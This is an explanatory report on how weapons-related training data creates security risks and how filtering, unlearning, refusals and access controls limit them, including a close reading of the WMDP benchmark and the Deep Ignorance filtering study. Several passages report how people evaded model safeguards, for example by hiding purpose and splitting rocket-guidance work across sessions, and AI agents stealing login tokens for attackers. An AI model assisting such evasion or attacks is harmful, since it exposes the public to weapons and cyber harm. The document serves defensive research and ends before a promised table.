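# Weapons-related data in AI training: the security risks, and how filtering, unlearning and controlled access limit them

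## The basic terms and the tests used

Large language models learn from large collections of text and code. A small part of this material is relevant to weapons, such as research papers on viruses, chemistry references and programs for breaking into computers. Security specialists group the most serious subjects as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and AI developers usually treat cyberattacks alongside them. Much of the material is dual-use knowledge, meaning that it can be used for both good and harm. Developers can try to limit the harm before training, after training, or when people use the model, and each option has drawbacks.

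Virology papers on how viruses infect cells and change over time help a model assist with vaccine research, but they may also help a malicious user. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, gives this example and warns that removing all such content would severely degrade models for legitimate science, medicine and security work.

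Developers also need hazardous text, because recognising dangerous requests or documents requires examples of them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept hazard-related biology out of a language model's training data. To do that, they first had to train a classifier, a model that sorts items into classes (here hazardous and harmless). Its training set of 198,184 documents mixed biology papers that experts had labelled as hazard-related with ordinary biology and general text.

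### How a model comes to hold knowledge

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. The weights store what the model has learned, but not as separate passages of text, so nobody can remove what it knows about a given virus by finding and deleting a paragraph.

Most of the learning happens in pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Before pretraining, developers collect the data, remove duplicates, cut some harmful content and balance the sources. Data filtering, the removal of chosen material before the model learns from it, is part of this preparation.

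Pretraining sometimes uses different mixes of text at different stages. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens (word pieces), then on 50 billion more, with a larger share of instructional and specialist material in the second batch. A developer who filtered only the first batch would leave this more specialized material unfiltered.

Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but unrefined behaviour. Post-training then shapes how it behaves. Much of this is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of radiology images for a model meant to help radiologists. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which they reward outputs they want and penalise outputs they don't. The model learns to decline some requests during post-training, but these refusals can fail while the underlying knowledge, which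 comes mostly from pretraining, remains.

### Closed and open weights

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users reach the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer can screen inputs and outputs, watch for patterns of misuse, close accounts, and fix a weakness for all users at once.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer can't see how people use the copies and can't recall them. Screening that ran on the developer's servers no longer applies, because whoever runs the model decides what other software runs with it. Users can also fine-tune the model on any data they like, so tamper resistance matters. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to restore a removed capability when people can modify the model's weights.

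There are good reasons to release weights anyway. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the decentralisation of power and the safety research that open models make possible. It also puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones. If that gap holds, protections that depend on a company's servers will delay misuse by only months, because a comparable model without them will soon be available for download. Safeguards built into the weights therefore matter more than open-weight models' current market share might suggest.

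### What a safeguard can change

A safeguard can stop a model from answering, remove knowledge from it, or keep it from learning that knowledge at all. People often use the same words for all three, but distinguishing them is useful.

In post-training, developers teach a model to refuse certain requests by showing it many examples of requests it should turn down. The model learns to turn down similar ones, but the knowledge is still in its weights, so a user who finds the right wording may get it out. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to an earlier edition of the same international report, found that skilled attackers given ten tries still got past safeguards about half the time. That figure comes from developers' own tests of models released up to mid-2025, and the rate had been falling.

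An output classifier is a separate model that reads each reply, and often the request as well, and blocks anything it classifies as hazardous. Adding one makes a system harder to bypass than refusals alone, because an attacker has to get past two models instead of one. But the classifier is not part of the main model's weights, so anyone who downloads the main model can run it without the classifier.

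Unlearning changes an already trained model to remove chosen knowledge or stop the model from showing it. Pan and Wang (2026) observe in *ICCU* that such methods often suppress a behaviour without removing the underlying knowledge, which leaves it open to relearning. The Frontier Model Forum raises the same concern and adds that a model may infer removed facts from related ones that remain.

Pan and Wang call their method unlearning even though it changes none of the model's weights, which shows how loosely the field uses the term. A language model reads the material to be forgotten and writes plain-language rules about it, and the system then checks each request against those rules. With one 14-billion-parameter model, it refused 96% of hazard-related biology questions in a test set and only about 3% of general-knowledge questions. That is a good result for a guard on a closed service. But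 someone with the weights could run the model without the rules, so when judging safeguards, the method should be grouped with refusals and classifiers.

Data filtering keeps a model from learning the material at all, so there should be nothing left to extract or revive. However, the developer must decide what to filter before the most expensive stage of training, and changing that decision later means repeating much of that stage. Filtering also does not prevent a problem described by the Frontier Model Forum, in which a model combines harmless pieces of general science into something harmful that no single document contained.

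Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, propose that a company serve the public the model after unlearning and give approved researchers the full version. This is similar to the restricted tests that some hazardous work requires.

### Knowledge and capability

In this report, knowledge means the ability to answer factual questions, and capability means the ability to help someone complete a task. A student can pass a written exam in organic chemistry and still fail in the laboratory, and a model that recites facts about a subject may be little use to someone stuck partway through a task. O'Brien and colleagues note that their own tests of biological facts do not measure whether a model could assist an attack, since that may also require reading images or using software tools over many steps.

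A model that lacks a fact can still use it if the fact appears in a document the model is given. This may be useful for a closed service, since the company could provide a reference library to trusted users only.

Li and colleagues accept that a high score does not make a model unsafe, and that the physical side of building a weapon, such as getting equipment, may be the real obstacle. They argue that testing knowledge is still worthwhile because automation and outsourcing could weaken the physical obstacles over time, and because knowledge adds to the risk even while those obstacles remain. This seems right, but it makes a knowledge test more useful for checking whether a removal worked than for judging how dangerous a model is. A model that cannot answer background questions in a field is unlikely to be much help there from memory, but a perfect score does not show how much help a model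 could give.

### The WMDP benchmark

Most of this research relies on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li and colleagues released in 2024. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. More than half the questions are about cybersecurity, so an overall score would mostly reflect that subject, and researchers normally report each subject separately.

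The questions are proxies for the most dangerous knowledge, because a public exam on that knowledge would itself spread it. They cover related material that is safe to publish, on the theory that a model that can answer them can probably answer questions about the hazardous material too, and that a method that removes the safer knowledge will also remove the hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues dropped any question that subject experts flagged as sensitive. Two further experts checked every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers then reviewed the whole set against US export controls.

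Li and colleagues kept the 122 sensitive biology questions they had discarded private and tested one model, Zephyr-7B, on them before and after unlearning. Both times, its accuracy on the private questions was close to its accuracy on the public ones. This is some evidence, though not much, that the public questions work as a proxy for the sensitive ones. The test used only one fairly small model, and with 122 questions, chance alone can move a score by roughly nine percentage points in either direction.

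In the standard setup, the tester counts whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer, rather than reading a written reply. A model that would decline the same question in conversation still has a most probable letter. WMDP in this form therefore measures a model's knowledge and gives very little information about whether it would share that knowledge with a user. For this reason Pan and Wang, whose method only blocks answers, counted refusals instead.

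### Reading a score

With four options, blind guessing gets 25%, so that is the floor and not zero. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. If it knows a share *k* of the answers, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*) × 25%, and turning that around gives

*k* = (score − 25) / 75, with the score in percentage points.

Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% on the biology questions and 44.0% on the cybersecurity questions. By this formula, it got about half of the biology answers and about a quarter of the cybersecurity answers right without guessing, a wider gap than the one between the raw scores.

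The 25% floor creates a second problem. If unlearning turned a model's output into noise, the model would also score 25% on WMDP, and the unlearning would look successful. Researchers therefore also run a general test, most often MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which covers 57 topics in science, law, history, philosophy and other fields and has the same 25% floor. They hope for a WMDP score near the floor and an MMLU score that has barely changed.

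Li and colleagues' comparison of unlearning methods shows why a drop in hazardous knowledge should be judged alongside any drop in general knowledge. Selective synaptic dampening, a method designed for image models, cut Zephyr-7B's biology score from 63.7% to 50.2%. But it also cut the MMLU score from 58.1% to 40.7%, so the model lost more general knowledge than hazardous knowledge.

MMLU's average over 57 topics can hide a large drop in one of them. Li and colleagues' method lowered Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score by only one point, but accuracy on introductory virology and computer security dropped steeply. O'Brien and colleagues therefore split the test, reporting one score for 53 topics with no close tie to biology and another for high-school and college biology. They left out virology because it overlaps too much with WMDP. That was sensible, but it leaves damage to virology knowledge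 unmeasured. Virology is where a medical researcher would notice the damage first, and it is also where these tests are least able to distinguish the forgetting a developer intends from unwanted forgetting.

### The longest answer

WMDP's best-known weakness is that a model can score above chance on the biology part without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, which the formula above converts to knowing 28% of the subject. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) had earlier put the score at 42%, and it also reported that options such as "All of the above" are right most of the time.

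The same paper tested Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on multiple-choice questions with the four options in all 24 possible orders. The model answered 172 questions correctly in every order. When the researchers removed the questions and left only the options, it still got 39 of those 172 right in every order, so consistent correct answers don't always show knowledge.

A model that answers multiple-choice questions without seeing the question text is not always cheating. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, distinguishes two ways of doing this. The model may pick the odd one out, which is a trick, or it may infer the question from the options and then answer it, which takes real knowledge.

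O'Brien and colleagues removed every biology question that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868 of the 1,273. The cut probably removed some sound questions too, by *BenchMarker*'s distinction, but a smaller test that is harder to game is worth the loss. They also built a 1,076-question version that measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. The model is never shown the options together, so it can't pick out the longest.

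On the full biology set, random guessing scores about 25%, but always picking the longest option scores 46% without any knowledge of biology. A fall from 64% to 46% could therefore mean that a model has lost nearly all its biology knowledge but can still guess from cues such as option length. After Li and colleagues' unlearning method, Zephyr-7B scored 31.2%, well below what picking the longest option would achieve. The method probably did more than delete facts, and left the model unable to respond sensibly to questions on the subject at all.

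## How weapons-related training data can create a security risk

Training a model on weapons-related text gives it knowledge that some of its users should not have. The resulting risk is inherent, in the strict sense, if it follows from the training itself, whatever anyone does afterwards. In that case, the only sound response is to keep the text out of training. Developers have more choices if the risk also depends on who can use the model and how well its owner guards it.

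The argument for an inherent risk has three premises:

1. The model retains some of the material in its training data.
2. Some people who can use the model are not entitled to that material.
3. The controls on the model's output are imperfect.

If all of these hold, someone will eventually get material they are not entitled to. How soon depends on the number of attempts. Suppose, as a simplification, that each attempt to get past the controls succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then

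1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 0.1%, the chance of a leak is about 10% after a hundred attempts, 63% after a thousand and 99% after five thousand. A public chatbot could easily receive thousands of attempts, while a model that only twenty approved engineers can use may never receive one. Even with the same weights and controls, a leak could therefore be almost certain from the public chatbot but unlikely from the restricted model.

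Controls are imperfect. In the developers' tests that Bengio and colleagues collected, skilled attackers got past them about half the time within ten tries. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on abuse of its Claude models, describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group hid what the software was for and split the work across many sessions so that no single session showed the whole purpose.

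The argument's only premise about training is that the model retains the weapons-related material. The owner decides later who may use the model and what controls to put on it, and could end the risk by deleting every copy of the weights. The argument therefore doesn't show that the risk is strictly inherent, but it does support the weaker and still important conclusion that once the weights hold the material, someone has to guard them for as long as they exist. How much of the danger comes from training and how much from what happens later depends on how the harm would occur.

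### Repeating memorised text

Training data can cause harm most directly when the model repeats a sensitive passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorisation as encoding a particular passage in the weights, so that the model gives it a very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output that passage. In a common test, researchers take a 100-token passage from the training data, give the model the first 50 tokens, and check whether it continues with the other 50.

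Language models do not have room to store all their training text. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models and estimated that each could memorise about 3.6 bits per weight, where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Beam, an open-weight model released in 2026, has 501 billion weights and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). At 3.6 bits per weight, Beam could memorise less than a tenth of a bit per token, far too little to store the whole text word for word. This estimate is rough because the largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion weights and Beam has a different design.

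Measurements also show that models memorise only some passages. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. These are averages for particular models and test procedures, so they are a poor guide to whether a model has memorised a particular passage. Even at 0.1%, a model would memorise a thousand passages out of a million.

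Models are more likely to memorise passages that are repeated in their training data, and larger models memorise more, according to research reviewed in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). This probably helps explain the results of *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), which tried to recover books from four commercial models. In most cases, the researchers got near-verbatim text from at least part of the first chapter before the output diverged from the original. They did not need to bypass the safeguards of two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. An obscure technical report may be harder to recover, because it may appear online only once, while a popular book may appear in many copies and quotations.

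*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) tracked passages through the training of Pythia-1B, a small research model, and found that a lot of the memorisation happened early. Cleaning only the later batches of data may therefore be too late to prevent much of it.

A model can reproduce a passage exactly without having memorised it, because capable models can copy text from the prompt or complete a predictable sentence. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives the example of ChatGPT reproducing a *Star Trek* quotation that was probably in its training data, and also some original prose that was not. The paper therefore recommends comparing the model's probabilities for training passages with those for similar passages it has never seen, and counting only the probability above that baseline as memorisation. This is the right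 test for a researcher who wants to know what the weights contain, but it matters less to a security officer, because the model discloses a secret whether it remembered it or guessed it.

A low memorisation rate offers some reassurance to an organisation worried about secret documents, but almost none to one worried about hazardous scientific knowledge. A model can't work out an informant's name or a set of coordinates from general principles, so it has to memorise them or be given them. But a model that has learned the general patterns of chemistry or virology can answer questions about the field without reproducing a sentence from any paper. Morris and colleagues distinguish memorisation from generalisation, and found that as training data outgrows a model's capacity, the model memorises less about its particular dataset and begins to generalise.

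Repeating memorised text adds very little risk if the text is already public, since anyone could read the original. Memorising secret text creates a new danger because the model then holds a second copy, which it can output in pieces. That copy exposes the secret only once someone without permission can query the model or obtain its weights.

### Combining scattered public facts

A harmless fact can become sensitive when combined with facts from other documents. Suppose one report mentions that a vehicle's radio fails in heavy rain, another that the repair is two years late, and a third how many vehicles still need it. A reader who puts them together learns how weak the fleet is and for how long. The same problem arises in science, where the Frontier Model Forum worries about models combining harmless pieces of general scientific knowledge.

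On 30 July 2026, Amy Henninger, who runs the Pentagon office that tests whether new weapons work, restricted access to 25 years of the office's unclassified annual reports, according to Kurs' *Pentagon hid weapons test reports for 25 years because of AI*. The stated fear, as summarised in the OECD's *Pentagon Removes Public Access to Weapons Testing Reports Over AI-Driven Security Risks* (2026), is that adversaries could use AI to turn the reports into detailed profiles of weaknesses. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story, explains that the reports covered weapons' performance and maintenance problems. Together with yearly assessments by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, they had been the main public source on major weapons programmes. They are now on a network for people with a military access card.

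The fear that weapons-related training data can create a security risk is reasonable. Anthropic's misuse report describes a user in China who had Claude collect public information on directed-energy weapons, which damage targets with microwaves or other focused energy. The user drew on more than a dozen open and commercial databases, mapped the companies that supply the parts, and produced a 23-page report for senior officials about one military's programmes. Anthropic judged that the work met the standard of a state intelligence service. Claude searched, compared and wrote, and most of the facts apparently came from sources the user supplied or looked up.

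Withdrawing the test reports probably does little to keep the old ones out of training data. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that the files were still on the same Pentagon website on 17 August because the department had removed only the links, and POGO has since posted its own copies. Anyone who wanted the old reports has had 25 years to download them, and companies that collect web text for training have probably done so. Withholding can do more to protect future reports, but the objections to secrecy are stronger there. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) says that the law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of any classified report, and that Congress has intended this for over 40 years. Oversight also has a safety purpose. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026)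 reports that Congress put the director's office in charge of live-fire testing in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley, an armoured vehicle.

This risk comes from a model's ability to read many documents and connect them, which it can learn from almost any large body of text. A model that has never seen the reports can still combine them if a user supplies them, so removing them from the training data would slow an adversary down very little.

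### Secrets inside an organisation

Training creates a much greater security risk when the data is secret and the users have different permissions. MIT Technology Review (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Models such as Claude were already used on classified systems to answer questions, including to analyze targets in Iran, but they were not trained on the data they processed there. Training could put information from surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the models' weights.

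The plan includes some protections. Training would take place in a data centre that may host classified projects, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, require company staff to have security clearance to see it, and test the models with unclassified data first.

These measures deal mostly with outsiders. Aalok Mehta, an AI policy specialist, distinguishes leaks to the public from leaks within the military. Leaks to the public are easier to prevent, since the military can run the model on a closed network and control what leaves it. Leaks within the military are harder to prevent because the people asking the questions are legitimate users. *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models* (2026), a summary of the magazine's story, likewise calls misuse inside the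 Pentagon the real problem.

The internal problem is hard to solve because a clearance does not entitle its holder to see everything. An analyst who works on one operation may have no right to know that another exists. A document store can enforce this rule by checking each file's label against the reader's permissions. A trained model has one set of weights for all its users. Training blends the files together, and nobody can reliably tell which of them a given answer drew on, so there is no label to check. A logistics officer who asks where to put a fuel depot might get advice that reflects the position of a listening post that only a few dozen people are supposed to know about. The officer and the people monitoring the system might not notice the leak.

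An organisation could reduce the problem by training a separate model for each set of permissions, but that would be expensive and would work only if the documents were labelled correctly. The Pentagon has doubts about its own labelling. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that an October memo blamed outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction" in the department. An organisation could instead restrict the model to people with permission to see all the training documents, but that would leave few users. The simplest option is to keep secret documents out of the training data and, when someone asks a question, give the model only those that the person may read.

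Some approved users are not trustworthy. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of threats and safeguards, treats insiders as a distinct danger because they can get round verification, authorisation and monitoring. This makes safeguards in the model less effective against them.

Classified knowledge in a model's weights would also complicate a change of supplier. The Pentagon's later announcements have concerned using models rather than training them on classified data. *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that in May the Pentagon agreed with seven companies to use their AI on classified systems. At the same time, it was dropping Anthropic after a dispute over contract terms. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quoted a senior official's estimate that about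 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September. If Anthropic had trained a model on classified data, someone would now have to guard or destroy the weights, and ownership of the original documents would not settle who was responsible for doing so.

This source of harm comes closest to being an inherent risk, because training removes the separation between documents that the access rules rely on, and only retraining or a very dependable form of unlearning can restore it. The risk still depends on who uses the model. If everyone who can query it is allowed to read all of its training documents, it cannot leak restricted information to anyone inside the organisation.

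### Stolen, released and copied models

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the owner's controls, as anyone can with an open-weight model. A stolen model could also hold more hazardous knowledge than a released one, because a developer who expects to keep the weights private has less reason than one planning a release to test for such knowledge and try to remove some of it.

A competitor can also copy much of what a model can do without stealing the model, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation, and companies often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In its misuse report, Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of secretly distilling Claude through thousands of fake accounts. It counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 that it attributes to Alibaba, and over 23 million that it attributes to Moonshot.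 Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in accusing them, but how distillation works is well understood.

Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model, meaning one trained on another model's outputs, can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. The distilled model picks up general reasoning ability, which is useful for almost any task, but not the original model's safeguards. If this finding is right, a developer could remove every weapons-related document from its training data and still pass on some dangerous capability, because the company copying the model can add the missing knowledge from other sources.

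Training determines how much harm a stolen or released copy of a model could do, but whether such a copy exists depends on security. Once the weights are out, the knowledge in them stays available for as long as anyone keeps a copy. This is the closest the risk comes to being "inherent" in the strict sense, but it still requires a theft or release as well as the training.

### How much help a model adds

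The opposing argument is that weapons-related training data adds little to the danger. Much of it is already public, so a determined person could find it without AI. Making a weapon also takes practical skill that text does not teach. And a model with good controls may help an attacker hardly more than a search engine would. Researchers have tested these claims by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet, and they call the difference uplift.

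Information can be public and still be hard for novices to use without an AI model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience sets of hard problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants who had AI models as well as the internet were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information.

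Results are more mixed for planning an attack than for answering questions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study for Amazon, covered 527 non-experts across all four CBRN domains. Some wrote plans with only a search engine, some had an unreleased model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

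Only the radiological plans met that standard. In the chemical domain, experts judged 69% of the model-assisted plans to contain expert-level instruction, but the plans as a whole did not improve enough to meet it. The standard is demanding, and the model may still have helped in domains that fell short. It did improve the operational side of chemical plans that people had already drafted. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would have worked. Amazon then added safety training and updated its content filters, and on a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. That supports the view that a secured model adds less risk, at least for non-experts who have no access to the weights.

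The best evidence that practical skill is a barrier comes from a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks that together stand in for making a virus. About half had AI models with the safety filters turned off, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense for work that depends on seeing how someone else does it.

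This result does not rule out that AI helped. So few people finished that one more success in the AI group would have almost closed the gap. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed, and they calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. AI could therefore have slightly hindered people or helped them quite a lot, but it probably did not help enormously.

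In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would go with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. The mid-2025 result was well short of fivefold, but models have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic believes its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents can now do some biological design work themselves, so a novice's failure to ask the right questions may matter less than it did in these trials.

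The argument that attackers need practical skill as well as information is much stronger for biology than for cyberattacks. An attack on a computer network needs no laboratory, and an AI agent can both explain the attack and carry it out. Anthropic's misuse report describes individuals running campaigns against many victims that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. In one campaign, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, which have stronger safeguards, though some may have gone undetected.

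Experts may be more important to study than novices. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI help for experts matters more and will become dangerous first. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that states may gain relatively less from AI because they can already do so much, but that even a modest improvement could matter more when they have specialists and advanced laboratories to use it.

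The biological cases in Anthropic's report fit this view, since they involve working scientists, not amateurs. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, nor does it take the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on a dangerous virus. Because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger models, the researcher could use only the weakest ones, which Anthropic judges gave limited and mostly clerical help. In another case, a stronger model, Opus 5, drafted a whole grant application in about an hour. The classifiers allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Elsewhere, a platform that resold access to several companies' models used a more permissive competitor for requests that Claude would refuse.

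These scientists used Claude mostly for data analysis, study design, drafting and editing. Some of this help drew on the model's knowledge of published research, which a developer could reduce by filtering the training data, but much of it needed only general scientific ability. Removing hazardous documents would probably hinder a novice more, because a novice doesn't know the material and has to get it from the model.

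## Filtering hazardous documents before training

A pretraining collection can hold hundreds of millions of documents, so developers have to use software to identify the hazardous ones and delete them before training. The software misses some hazardous documents and deletes some harmless ones.

### How a filter works

A developer who filters documents, and wants to know whether it worked, goes through six steps:

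1. Score each document for how likely it is to be hazardous.
2. Choose a threshold, meaning the highest score a document can have and still stay in.
3. Remove every document above the threshold.
4. Replace the lost volume with other text.
5. Train a model on the result.
6. Compare it with a twin trained in the same way on unfiltered data.

The score can come from anything from a count of suspicious words to a large language model's judgement. Choosing the threshold is partly a policy decision, since a lower one catches more hazardous documents but also deletes more harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls this trade-off inevitable because developers must either leave some dangerous content in or give up data that is useful for other things. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents.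 This makes the trade-off worse, because a document filter has to keep or delete the whole document.

Replacing the removed text keeps the comparison fair. A model trained on less text usually learns less about everything, so without the replacement, a lower score on hazardous questions might only reflect a shorter training run. The subject of the replacement text also matters. If a filter deletes thousands of biology papers and the developer replaces them with sports news, the model will probably learn less about ordinary biology as well as the hazardous kind.

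Training a twin model for comparison is the expensive part of these experiments. O'Brien and colleagues' computing contract for all the pretraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* came to $476,000, even though their models were well below the state of the art. The developer of a leading commercial model would have to pay for pretraining, the most expensive stage, twice. The published experiments therefore use fairly small models.

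### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers measure a filter's mistakes by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of removed documents that were hazardous, so a filter with low precision throws away harmless text. Recall is the share of all hazardous documents that the filter removed. When it is low, hazardous text remains in the training data.

Suppose a test collection has 1,000 documents, 100 of them hazardous, and a filter removes 120 documents, of which 90 are hazardous. Its precision is 90/120, or 75%, and its recall is 90/100, or 90%. The F1 score combines them:

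F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is 82%. Unlike an ordinary average, F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. A filter that deleted all 1,000 documents would have 100% recall and 10% precision, which average 55%, but its F1 score would be 18%.

A filter with a good F1 score on a test collection can have much lower precision on the web, where hazardous documents are much rarer. The filter in this example wrongly removed 30 of the 900 harmless documents, or about 3.3%. With the same error rates on a million web pages, of which 1,000 are hazardous, it would catch 900 of the hazardous pages but also delete about 33,300 harmless ones. Its precision would fall from 75% to under 3%.

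F1 also gives equal weight to missing a hazardous page and deleting a harmless one. A developer worried about weapons might accept deleting thirty harmless pages to catch one hazardous page, but might hesitate if the thirty were medical research.

### The filter in *Deep Ignorance*

The most complete public test of document filtering is *Deep Ignorance*, which appeared in August 2025 and then at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a filter that could process more than 400 million documents without too much computation, so they put a crude stage before a careful one.

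The crude stage searched for keywords. From 15,231 papers that experts had labelled as hazard-related, a language model extracted scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term only if hazard-related papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. A document with two or more of these terms was treated as suspect. The search runs very quickly on ordinary processors, and it cleared more than 90% of documents without further review.

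The more careful stage of filtering uses a classifier, a small language model that estimates how likely each suspect document is to be hazard-related. It processes long documents in pieces and flags the whole document if any piece scores too high. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so a classifier trained only on those might have missed the same material in a lecture or a news story. O'Brien and colleagues broadened the training data by having one language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and another label about 75,000 web documents.

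The filtering stages were tested in different combinations. The "strong filter" uses keywords alone and deletes every document they flag. It removed 8.42% of the documents (roughly 35 million) in the first 500 billion tokens of training and 9.36% of those in the last 50 billion. The "weak filter" treats the first 500 billion tokens the same way but also uses the classifier for the last 50 billion, where it removed 4.96% of the documents.

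Even the weak filter was strict. O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier's threshold at about 0.01, so the filter removed any document that the classifier rated more than about 1% likely to be hazard-related. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would have removed only 2.02% of the documents in that last stage.

In O'Brien and colleagues' test on labelled documents, the keyword stage had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. When they added labelled web documents, recall stayed at 98% and precision fell to 44%. About a third of the documents in their test set were hazard-related, a far higher share than on the web, so precision in real use must have been lower still. In the first 500 billion tokens, the keyword stage flagged 8.42% of documents, but the classifier rated only 0.94% of all documents as more likely hazard-related than not. This suggests that roughly eight in nine flagged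 documents were harmless, if the classifier was right.

Examples from O'Brien and colleagues support this. Even the weak filter removed a report on oil prices, a page about a 2020 college basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. News about the pandemic's social and economic effects was a common source of false alarms. Translation exercises were another likely source, because the classifier was trained only on English text.

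O'Brien and colleagues write that their filters probably have high false-positive rates. They chose to delete too much because they were more worried about missing hazardous documents. The University of Oxford's announcement of the work, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, is therefore wrong to say that the method removed "only the relevant materials".

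A keyword filter with 98% recall can still miss many relevant documents. The 0.94% that the classifier rated as probably hazard-related amounts to about 3.9 million documents. If those were 98% of the relevant documents in the collection, the keywords missed about 80,000 others. This is only an illustration, since nobody has labelled the collection by hand.

Running both stages of the filter on all the data, including making examples for the classifier and training it, took 0.83% as much computation as training one model. The weak filter took 0.61%. Preparing the classifier accounted for about 70% of the larger figure, and that part need not grow with the size of the collection. Filtering took a larger share of machine time. It occupied 80 chips for about a day and a half, while training one model took about five days on 128 chips. That is a little under a fifth as many chip-days, although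 one filtering run can serve any number of models.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, changing only the data. They repeated some of the remaining documents in the filtered datasets to make up for the text removed. In the last stage of training with the weak filter, they also included extra documents that the keywords had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same.

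The table shows scores for hazard-related biology on the two corrected versions of WMDP, where lower is better, and for general knowledge, where higher is better. In the "options apart" version, the model never sees the four options together. Chance is 25% on both WMDP versions and on MMLU.

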